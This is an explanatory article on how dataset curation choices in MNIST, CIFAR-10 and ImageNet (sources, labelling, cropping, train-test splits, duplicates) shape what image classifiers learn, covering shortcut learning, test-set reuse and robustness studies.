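# How the curation of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shapes what vision models learn

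## How a labelled image dataset is made and what a network learns from it

Image classification is the task of choosing the one class from a fixed list that fits a picture. The list may hold the ten digits, or "cow" and "camel", or a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, researchers collect pictures, label each with the name of its class, and run a program that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels, rather than writing the rule themselves. The rule it finds depends on which pictures they used, and therefore on curation, which is all the choices that turn raw material into a dataset. Much of the research on image classification has relied on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits from two groups of writers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, found by web search and checked by paid crowd workers). Each serves as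 a benchmark, which means that researchers compare models on the same data using the same measure.

### Training and testing

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A model is a formula that turns those numbers into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 did this in about the simplest way possible. As Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe it, the machine read 20 by 20 points, multiplied each by a weight, added up the results and chose between two classes according to whether the sum was positive. After every wrong answer it corrected its weights. Modern neural networks stack many layers of such sums, but they still learn by small corrections, each of which shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average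 error on the training set:

average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of training images, x an image, y its label, f the model, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's scores depart from the label. Any change to the weights that lowers the average penalty counts as an improvement, even if the model identifies cows from parts of the image other than the cow.

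Two families of network appear throughout the research. A convolutional network slides filters a few pixels wide across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where each filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to those maps to detect larger combinations of patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes every patch's list using a weighted mixture of all the patches' lists, so distant parts of the picture can influence each other from the first layer on. The mixing weights depend on what the patches contain.

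A model could reach zero training error by memorising the training images, so researchers score it on a separate test set of labelled images. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice is correct.

### The steps of curation

A dataset's class list determines how useful each visual clue is to a model. If the only classes are cows and camels, the model can use anything that separates typical pictures of the two, such as the grass around the cows. Adding sheep and goats, which also stand on grass, makes grass much less useful for identifying cows. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the term negative set bias for this dependence on what a dataset treats as "the rest of the world". ImageNet's list includes more than a hundred dog breeds, which pushes models to learn fine differences between similar animals.

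The team next chooses where to get its images. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes an availability bias, in which dataset creators use whatever source is most convenient, such as search engines or older datasets built for another purpose. People who volunteer photographs may also differ from the wider population in where they live and in their social and economic position. The team's cow photographs may then come mostly from a few countries and show mostly those countries' breeds and fences.

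The search query narrows the material again. A search for "cow" returns pictures that somebody has connected with that English word, and the platform ranks them. *Seeing the Unseen* (2022), which examines five open visual datasets, counts this limiting and ranking of sources among the main points where a platform's existing bias enters a collection. A photograph captioned "cow" probably has the cow as its subject, so cows that appear only incidentally will be scarce.

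Search results contain mistakes, so the team pays people to confirm the class of each candidate image. If it keeps only the images on which several people agree, it tends to lose pictures of distant cows or cows behind hedges. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI systems, links crowdsourced collection to an excess of iconic views of a single object.

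The images are then labelled, and many datasets allow only one label per image, even when it shows several objects. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of a dog sitting on a street. "Street sign" may be a sensible answer, but it counts as an error if the label is "dog". To score well, a model has to learn which of several objects the dataset's labels tend to name.

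Networks usually take pictures of one fixed size, so they have to be cropped and scaled. Photographers already tend to place objects in the middle of the frame, which *Salient Object Detection* (2014) calls centre bias, and cropping around the middle adds to it. An animal's position and apparent size therefore vary less in these pictures than they would in a field. Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail such as hair.

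Finally, the team splits the images into training and test sets. The split is usually random, so both sets contain pictures from the same farm, perhaps from the same afternoon. A similar problem arises with camera traps, which take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) reports that most earlier systems for recognising animals had used the same camera locations for training and testing. A model could therefore be tested on pictures containing the same trees and rocks as its training pictures.

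Splitting data by source instead of at random is an old idea. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs began assembling 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, so his test measured performance on unfamiliar handwriting. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first use of a train-test split. Bledsoe's error rate was about 60%, which he attributed to the small amount of data.

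### Why the background wins

Suppose the team's training set has 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The thought experiment comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), but the figures are invented. The network could learn two rules. The background rule labels any animal on grass "cow" and any animal on sand "camel". The shape rule uses the animal's outline and is right 90% of the time, whatever the ground.

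The background rule makes 100 mistakes on the training set and the shape rule makes 200, so training favours the background rule. If someone then swaps the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule's accuracy falls to 5% while the shape rule's stays at 90%. The background rule's accuracy always equals the share of animals on their usual ground, and the curation of the dataset determines that share.

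| Share of animals on their usual ground | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training set) | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

Combining the shape clue with the background clue does not improve training accuracy if the two rules make their mistakes independently. In that case, the rules disagree on about 280 of the 2,000 training pictures, and the background is right in 190 of those cases and the shape in 90. Given only these two answers, the most accurate policy is to follow the background every time, which yields the same 95% accuracy as the background rule alone.

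It still has some value in training, because the usual penalty also depends on how confident the model is, and a camel-shaped animal on grass is a reason for lower confidence. But this incentive is weak. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the most common penalty encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. Background colour is one such predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls it a very easy signal and says that using it barely hurts the training error.

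*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows a similar problem with real pictures. Recognition systems correctly handle cows on Alpine pastures but miss or misname cows on a beach. These are single examples, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The paper's systematic evidence comes from twenty camera traps, where recognition was also poor at locations absent from the training data, especially for classification systems.

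A feature is a property of an image that a model uses to choose a label. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label within a dataset but not outside it. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and those it is tested or used on, such as the move from pasture to beach. Such a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

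Whether relying on grass counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the classifier is for. The background rule is the better of the two, by five percentage points, for sorting more pictures from the same website. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people too recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings. But removing those surroundings reduces people's accuracy much less than a network's, and most users of a cow detector presumably want it to find cows on beaches.

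### What the test set cannot show

A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same proportions as the full collection. In the example, about 95% of the test animals also appear against their usual background, so the background rule scores higher than the shape rule, as in training, with about 95% against about 90%. A larger test set would only measure these scores more precisely.

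Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to classify drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the class, because it had learned where the shapes were. At least three rules fit the original images (the outline, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on images of the same kind cannot show which one a network has learned. The choice of network also matters. This one connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer, and the researchers note that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut.

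Shuffling also discards useful information about which correlations are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The difference between the percentages is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but pooling and shuffling the pictures removes that sign.

A test score can only estimate a model's accuracy on further images from the same distribution as the test set, including any accuracy that comes from shortcuts. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this estimate: the test images must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

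The first of those conditions becomes harder to meet when researchers use one test set for years. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of test scores that results from choosing models repeatedly on the same test set. Hardt and Recht show how to produce it in a two-class problem by generating many models that guess at random, keeping those that score above 50% on the test set, and taking their majority vote. The vote scores well above 50% on the test set but still has only a 50% chance of being right on a new image.

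They also calculate how large the gap between test score and true accuracy can get. With n test images and k models fixed in advance, the largest gap grows no faster than √(log k / n). If each model may depend on earlier scores, the gap can reach the order of √(k / n). For 10,000 images and 1,000 models, ignoring constant factors, these are roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Researchers do not build models in the way that produces this worst case, but they often run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets.

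Adaptive overfitting and shortcuts are separate problems, but both produce a high score that fails to carry over to other pictures. A fresh test set from the same source would reveal the overfitting but not the shortcut.

### What a competition adds

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes making a benchmark by splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing any method on the training set, ranking the models on the test set and letting their builders compete. Ranking changes how researchers work. Hardt and Recht quote an account of a US government speech recognition programme in the 1980s, where researchers who had first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

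In the usual format everyone trains on the same fixed images, so teams work on improving their models rather than the data. On the cow and camel dataset, a team that improves the shape rule from 90% to 94% still loses to the background rule, and the top score goes to a team that finds a slightly better way of telling grass from sand. Nobody can win by photographing cows on beaches, because the rules fix the training images and the new photos would barely raise the test score anyway.

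It is hard to say in general how much improvement is missed when a benchmark fixes the dataset and varies only the model. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest in recognising handwritten Roman numerals that fixed the model and let participants change the training set. By removing bad labels, adding unusual cases and altering existing images, participants raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. The task was small and the dataset was designed to leave room for improvement, so a similar gain should not be assumed for ImageNet. *DataComp* (2023) later took the same approach with large collections of images and captions.

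*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) credited datasets with much of the progress in object recognition, but also recorded the complaint that they had reduced the field to a single performance number. The best defence of the format is the conclusion, reached by both Freiesleben and Zezulka and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that a model which beats another on ImageNet tends to beat it on other image datasets too, even though the accuracy figures differ.

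The cow and camel example would predict the opposite, since there the better rule becomes the worse one when the backgrounds change. A likely reason for the difference is that real models resemble each other far more than the two rules do. Hardt and Recht note that deep networks agree on which images are easy and which are hard more than their accuracies alone would imply. If all of them have learned from the same images and rely on the same background, the better ones may well stay ahead on beach images even though every score is lower, and the ranking would not reveal the fault they share.

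## MNIST: handwritten digits from two groups of writers

MNIST contains 70,000 small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made it in 1994 from digits that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered. The M stands for "modified". Its curation is unusually easy to study because Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced each picture to its NIST original and its writer.

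LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had already outgrown two smaller datasets. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 book chapter by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes the first as 1,200 digits written by twelve friends of the researchers, who had to write each digit inside a box. Recognition systems soon passed 99% accuracy, so the group dropped the set as too easy. The second came from handwritten zip codes on US mail. A program had separated the digits, and it cut about 2% of the test set badly. An upright fragment of a 7, for example, could look like a mislabelled 1. The test set also had only 2,007 digits, so an error rate of 3% meant about 60 mistakes, too few to distinguish between good systems reliably.

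### Census employees and students

In 1992 NIST held a competition in reading handwritten characters. The training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high-school students. Many competitors measured error rates below 1% on images they had held back from the training data but did much worse on the test, as LeCun and colleagues recount. NIST disclosed only afterwards that the two sets came from different groups of writers. Systems trained on the census digits got around 10% of the students' digits wrong.

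The students were "uncooperative", according to LeCun and colleagues, and some of their digits are very ambiguous. But the handwriting may not explain the whole difference. NIST cut the census digits out of their forms with an older program that failed more often, so the messiest of them may never have reached the dataset.

In *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) warned buyers that the results might appear in marketing literature. Their only recommendation was that buyers test any system on their own data in a realistic setting.

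LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who made MNIST, took a different lesson from the competition. *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's web page, argues that a learning experiment supports sensible conclusions only if the result does not depend on which data are used for training and which for testing. The group also had a technical reason, since its methods adjusted a model's complexity to suit the training data, which does not work properly if the test data come from a different distribution.

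They therefore put nearly 30,000 digits from 250 students into a new training set and nearly 30,000 from the other 250 into a new test set, then added census digits to bring each set to 60,000. They published only 10,000 of the test digits, possibly because computers at the time were slow to process large sets.

This changed what the test set measures. NIST's split measured how well a system trained on census employees' digits reads students' digits, whereas MNIST's measures how well a system trained on both groups reads digits by new people from those groups. No writer appears in both the training and test sets, but the shift between the groups no longer affects the score. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that such a shift could well occur in a real application, and thought it prudent to guard against it by tuning systems to the data they would encounter. Mixing the groups is reasonable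 for comparing learning algorithms, but a buyer who could not predict who would fill in the forms would have learned more from NIST's original split.

### From 128 pixels to 28

NIST's original images measure 128 by 128 pixels, and every pixel is either black or white. MNIST's makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. At the edge of a stroke, one pixel of the smaller image covers both black and white pixels of the original, so it becomes grey. They then placed the digit in a 28 by 28 frame, with its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, in the middle. Every MNIST digit therefore has roughly the same size and sits in the same place on an empty background.

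LeCun, Cortes and Burges note that some classification methods, particularly those that compare an image with stored templates, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by the box that encloses them.

The centring step also contains a rounding error. Yadav and Bottou found that the average digit's centre of mass lies half a pixel from the true centre of the frame. The offset is too small to notice by eye, but training on correctly centred digits gives "substantially worse performance" on the standard test set, although they do not say by how much. This happens because the test digits contain the same rounding error as the original training digits, and a network trained on the originals has adjusted its weights to it.

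### Recovering the lost digits

Nobody had kept a full record of the processing, and the only description was two paragraphs long. It did not specify how to crop the originals or how to round the centre of mass. It also gave the number of student digits as 58,527, but NIST's set contains 58,646.

Yadav and Bottou wrote a first version of the program from this description and from an old resizing routine that had survived in Lush, a software system descended from the Bell Labs group's own. The new pictures gave results like MNIST's in experiments, but so many handwritten digits look alike that the researchers could not match each picture to its MNIST counterpart. Then they noticed that the faintest zero in their set matched the faintest zero in MNIST, and they adjusted the program until the grey edge pixels agreed. They could then pair most of the digits automatically by finding the smallest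 pixel differences, and they used the worst-matched pairs to find the remaining mistakes. For instance, their set had one extra zero, which turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed.

They called the result QMNIST. Apart from 147 of the 60,000 training pictures, which are shifted by one pixel, no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tuned the program only on training pictures, so the test pictures are an independent check. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassifies between 0.80% and 0.82% of the 10,000 published test digits, whichever version is used for training and for testing.

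The reconstruction also showed that students wrote the first 5,001 digits of the published test set. The other 4,999 are consecutive digits from the census data, written by just 48 employees. The web page gives the reverse order, so anyone who relied on it to separate the easy half from the hard half probably had them backwards. The census digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error, so the error rate on the MNIST test set is roughly half the error rate on the students' digits. For example, a network that misread 1.6% of the students' digits and none of the employees' would have an overall error rate of 0.8%.

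Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had never published. No model had been selected using these digits, so they can be used to measure how much 25 years of reuse had inflated scores on the 10,000 published test digits. The table gives error rates for models trained on the original MNIST training set.

| Model | Published 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
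| k-nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model does worse on the recovered digits. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared. Other researchers found similar results when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. MNIST is the cleaner test because the recovered digits come from the same original pool as the published ones.

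Even so, it is hard to separate overfitting from luck. The margins of error for LeNet-5 (0.82% ± 0.2 and 1.08% ± 0.1) just overlap. The seven increases are also not independent evidence, since every model was tested on the same two sets of digits. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by looking at the k most similar training digits, is a useful comparison because it has so little to tune. The best k was the same on both sets, yet the error still rose by 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5's 0.26. This would be speculative for any single model, but the pattern suggests that errors rose partly because the published 10,000 digits happened to be easier.

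The order of the models hardly changes. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, but on the published set they had differed by only about four digits in 10,000.

### Why rankings outlast scores

According to Yadav and Bottou, the order of the models is stable because researchers compare them on the same digits. If the test set happens to be easy, it is easy for both models being compared, so much of that luck cancels out.

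In their example, classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. Both fail on the same 160. A alone fails on another 40 and B alone on another 10, so only these 50 digits tell them apart. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and A would lose about 25 of them. To see how unusual 40 against 10 is, one divides the difference by the square root of the total:

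(40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

A single comparison needs a value of about 1.7 to establish with 95% confidence that A is worse. With many comparisons, some results will look convincing by chance. The simplest protection is to divide the permitted 5% risk by the number of comparisons. This raises the required value only slowly, and 4.2 is enough for up to 4,545 comparisons.

The error rates become uncertain much sooner. A's error rate of 2% has a margin of about ±0.3 points if researchers use the test set once. Keeping the same level of confidence across 50 experiments widens the margin to about ±0.5 points, so A's true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes B's 1.7%.

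The figure of 4,545 holds only if researchers fix all the comparisons in advance. In practice they choose the next model after seeing the last score, and Hardt and Recht's bounds allow for much faster overfitting in that case. The argument also applies only to new digits of the same kind. Yadav and Bottou think a change in the data is far more dangerous than an overused test set.

### What clean digits let a network ignore

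Most MNIST pixels are almost pure background or almost pure ink, which makes it easier for a model to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes to a picture calculated to make the model fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an influential defence that trains networks on pictures altered in this way. The paper reports over 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, compared with 46% on CIFAR-10.

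*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) examined how much of this success depends on exact pixel values. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 (full ink). An ordinary convolutional network fell to 0% accuracy. A network with one extra step, which turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1, kept 64% accuracy. A background pixel raised to 0.3 still becomes 0 and an ink pixel lowered to 0.7 still becomes 1, so an attacker can only flip the grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes.

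The specially trained network kept 88%, so thresholding does not reproduce all of its success. But that comparison depends on the limit of 0.3, which the specially trained network was optimised for. The median change needed to fool the network was 0.34 for both networks. When attackers could change up to 12 pixels by any amount, the specially trained network dropped to 0%, below the ordinary network's 19%.

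*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that all three types of network it tested were more robust when trained on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the images or the task affect robustness across different designs.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested less contrived changes by altering the test digits in 15 ways, including blur, fog and rotation. A plain convolutional network with 99.22% accuracy on the original digits averaged 90.68% across the altered versions. (Their published average of 91.21% includes the unaltered digits.) Two of the alterations account for almost 60% of the lost accuracy. Replacing the digits with their outlines reduced accuracy to 67.17%, and moving them within the frame reduced it to 56.33%.

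The second result is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Its later layers can still depend on where patterns occur, however, and every training digit had been centred. After further training on shifted digits, the network classified 99.07% of them correctly, so it could learn to handle shifts but had not needed to for the original training set.

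Mu and Gilmer also tested three networks trained against adversarial perturbations. On brightened digits, these scored between 10.36% and 44.64%, compared with 97.32% for the plain network and about 10% for random guessing. Thresholding is a likely explanation, since brightening can raise the background above the cut-off.

A network's average score on MNIST-C does not estimate its performance on typical real digits. Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 alterations from 31 partly because they caused networks to fail, and set their strength accordingly. They checked by eye that the digits remained readable, but did not measure how well people read them.

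### Digits from other collections

Researchers can also test an MNIST model on digits from other collections. USPS contains handwritten digits from US mail, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View photographs, with varied lighting, fonts and backgrounds. Researchers still use these sets alongside MNIST, as in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026).

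In *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024) trained a small convolutional network on each set and tested it on all three. They scaled every picture to 28 by 28 pixels and converted the photographs to greyscale.

| Trained on | Tested on MNIST | Tested on USPS | Tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 43.1% | 23.7% |
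| USPS | 57.3% | 95.2% | 25.7% |
| SVHN | 57.1% | 59.7% | 86.9% |

The MNIST network correctly classifies fewer than half of the USPS digits, even though both datasets show single handwritten digits in grey. The SVHN network has the lowest accuracy on images like those it was trained on, but it beats the MNIST network on USPS by almost 17 points. Perhaps training on varied photographs made it rely less on a particular background or stroke style.

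This was a small replication with limited computing time, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Part of the drop on USPS may also come from how the digits are framed, because an MNIST digit fits inside a 20-pixel box with a border around it, while a postal digit stretched to 28 pixels may fill more of the image. When Choi and colleagues adapted the MNIST network using unlabelled postal digits, its accuracy on USPS rose to 68.9%.

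*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which classifiers were trained on characters with blue backgrounds and tested on characters with red backgrounds. They performed fairly well on USPS. On E-MNIST and K-MNIST, two other MNIST-style datasets, they did significantly worse than classifiers trained to handle the colour change.

The networks failed in these cases because the training pictures never varied in colour or position, so nothing in training penalised a rule that worked only for blue backgrounds or centred digits. This differs from the cow on the beach, where grass was a shortcut because it helped to predict the label "cow". A blue background or a centred position is the same for all ten digits, so it does not help to predict the label.

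## CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten classes

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto made it in 2009. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for the work and gave the dataset its name. MNIST's digits have an empty background, but these photographs show sky, water, grass and roads as well as the object, so a network can use many more features to tell the classes apart.

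### From 79 million pictures to 60,000

The photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman published in 2008. They took about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and ran each one through seven image search engines. Over eight months they downloaded 97 million pictures, shrinking each to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived because they lacked storage for the originals. About 79 million remained after they removed blank pictures and repeats under the same noun. No noun had more than about 3,000 pictures. Each picture's only label was the search term that had found it, and that label was often wrong.

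Krizhevsky's team paid students by the hour to remove the mistakes, so the students had no reason to rush. Each student took one class and looked through the pictures found under its name and under narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "frigate" for ship. The main test was whether the student would probably give the class name when asked to name the main object in the picture. The team told students to reject line drawings, cartoons and pictures with two equally prominent objects, even two of the same class. Students were to keep pictures of objects that were partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle, and some cluttered backgrounds were welcome. The team considered it worse to include a picture wrongly than to exclude one wrongly. It checked every label, then picked 5,000 pictures from each class at random for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

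Some of these choices make the task easier than sorting ordinary photographs. For example, Krizhevsky left pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck", so a network never has to classify vehicles that fall between the two. The instructions also specify much more about the object than about its surroundings, so how often a ship appears on blue water depends mainly on photographers and search engines. Krizhevsky noticed that one of his early classifiers seldom mistook animals for vehicles, though it sometimes mistook birds for airplanes. The sky behind them may be the reason, but birds and airplanes also have similar outlines at this size.

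In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the labels in Tiny Images included racist and misogynistic slurs. The collection also contained offensive pictures. Its creators withdrew it and asked other researchers to delete their copies. CIFAR-10 has only its ten harmless labels and is still in use, though the UC Irvine ML Repository warns on its *CIFAR-10* page that any dataset gathered from the web may contain sensitive information. Because of the withdrawal, researchers can no longer properly draw new pictures from CIFAR-10's own source. Before 2020 they had used such pictures to check models' CIFAR-10 scores, most notably in a new test set called CIFAR-10.1.

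### The same photograph in training and test

A popular photograph can appear under several nouns and on several websites, perhaps cropped or recoloured. Krizhevsky's team removed duplicates by comparing pixel values, with enough tolerance to catch re-saved files. This method can miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, and a random split may then put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

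Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such pairs by comparing the features a trained network computed for each picture, rather than the pixels. For each test picture they found the most similar training picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row were clearly different. The search found 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None was an exact copy, and most came from the same camera shot with different processing. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 narrower classes, the share was 10%.

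These counts depend heavily on the definition of a duplicate. Barz and Denzler mention that another group put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test pictures from Tiny Images, but calculated that a looser definition from earlier work would have given nearly 14 million.

A network can classify a duplicated test picture correctly by remembering the training copy. ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the test pictures that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, following the instructions originally given to the students, and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points. The "9% and 14%" in their abstract are relative changes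 and cover CIFAR-100 as well. Only two networks swapped places in the ranking, and their error rates had originally differed by 0.01 percentage points.

Even 0.41 points probably overstates the effect of memorisation. ResNet-110's error rate rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, or 51 more mistakes in 10,000. The rest of the test set stayed the same, so the network must have misclassified at least 51 of the roughly 325 replacements (16%), compared with about 18 at its usual error rate. The replacements seem to be harder than typical test pictures, perhaps because Barz and Denzler accepted only candidates that did not closely resemble existing ones. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which pre-trained networks on much larger collections, also found that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results.

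### Decisions based on a few dots

To find out what a network uses in a picture, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, deleted as much of each picture as they could without changing the network's decision.

Suppose a trained network labels a photograph "ship" with at least 99% confidence. The researchers' program tries masking each pixel in turn, replacing it with the dataset's average value. It permanently masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, then repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has ranked all 1,024. It then restores the pixels, starting with the last one masked, until confidence in "ship" is back to 99%. The restored pixels are called a sufficient input subset.

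For three convolutional networks, these subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or about 22 to 26 pixels. They look like scattered coloured dots.

Carter and colleagues tested whether such dots predict the label across the whole dataset. They kept the 51 highest-ranked pixels (5%) of every training and test picture, masked the rest, and trained new networks on these pictures alone. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random 5% of pixels. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

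| Network | Trained and tested on whole pictures | Trained on whole pictures, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Masking 95% of an image's pixels lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most, as long as a trained network chooses which pixels to keep. The original networks were slightly more confident when shown only the selected pixels than when shown whole pictures. When shown random pixels, they did no better than guessing.

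The selected pixels worked poorly for other networks trained on whole pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy. On the same selections, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start, 27.5% for VGG16 and 29.2% for ResNet20. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on, and that the training data do not determine which ones it uses.

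People did even worse. Four volunteers classified 100 test pictures that the networks had identified correctly and confidently. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible, and 68.2% with half visible. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, who had no training pictures, whereas the new networks had been trained on 50,000 masked ones.

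### Whether the pixels give away the answer

The results for the selected pixels have a weakness, because a network that had seen the whole picture chose them, and its choice may itself convey the answer. Someone who recognises a ship could choose 51 pixels that another person could learn to read as "ship", even if 51 random pixels from the same photograph would reveal little.

Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by having their program preserve confidence in the class the network predicted, not the true class. If the network mistook a dog for a cat, the program kept the pixels that supported "cat". This keeps the true label out of the selection, but the selection can still reflect the network's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time.

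One of Carter and colleagues' own checks suggests that selecting the pixels adds information. They trained each type of network on pixels selected by another type, and in every case accuracy was close to that of the network that had made the selection. ResNet20 scores 92.5% on whole pictures but 94.9% on pixels chosen by the stronger ResNet18, while ResNet18 falls from 95.2% to 92.5% on pixels chosen by ResNet20. They read this as evidence that the pixels hold real signals that any type of network can use. But a small network like ResNet20 should not score higher on 5% of a picture than on all of it unless the selection has added information.

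Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem, because no network is involved in choosing them. Accuracy is still 50% to 54%, about five times the rate for guessing. This is a safer estimate of how much information 51 pixels contain, and much of that information may be simple colour. Carter and colleagues suggest that blue sky, for instance, points to an airplane, a ship or a bird.

It is also unclear how much the dots explain about a model's decisions on whole pictures. A mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the original training set, and the program searches a huge number of combinations of dots for one that keeps the model's confidence high. The program may be finding the model's odd reactions to unfamiliar input, which would explain why the selections transfer so badly.

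Two other results suggest that the dots are somewhat related to ordinary performance. Networks needed fewer pixels for pictures they misclassified than for pictures they classified correctly, although their lower confidence on the misclassified ones should have had the opposite effect. When Carter and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing, accuracy fell by one to three points on the normal test set but rose by five to six points on CIFAR-10-C, a version with blur, noise and other damage. Part of that gain may come from training on damaged pictures.

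Each ImageNet picture in the experiment had 89,401 pixels, so ranking them one at a time would have needed about four billion evaluations per picture, which is far too slow. Carter and colleagues instead used the network's gradient, which estimates how much each pixel affects confidence, and removed 100 pixels at a time. The Inception v3 network scores 77.2% on whole ImageNet pictures. It scored 71.4% when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, and 64.5% when trained and tested on a random 10%.

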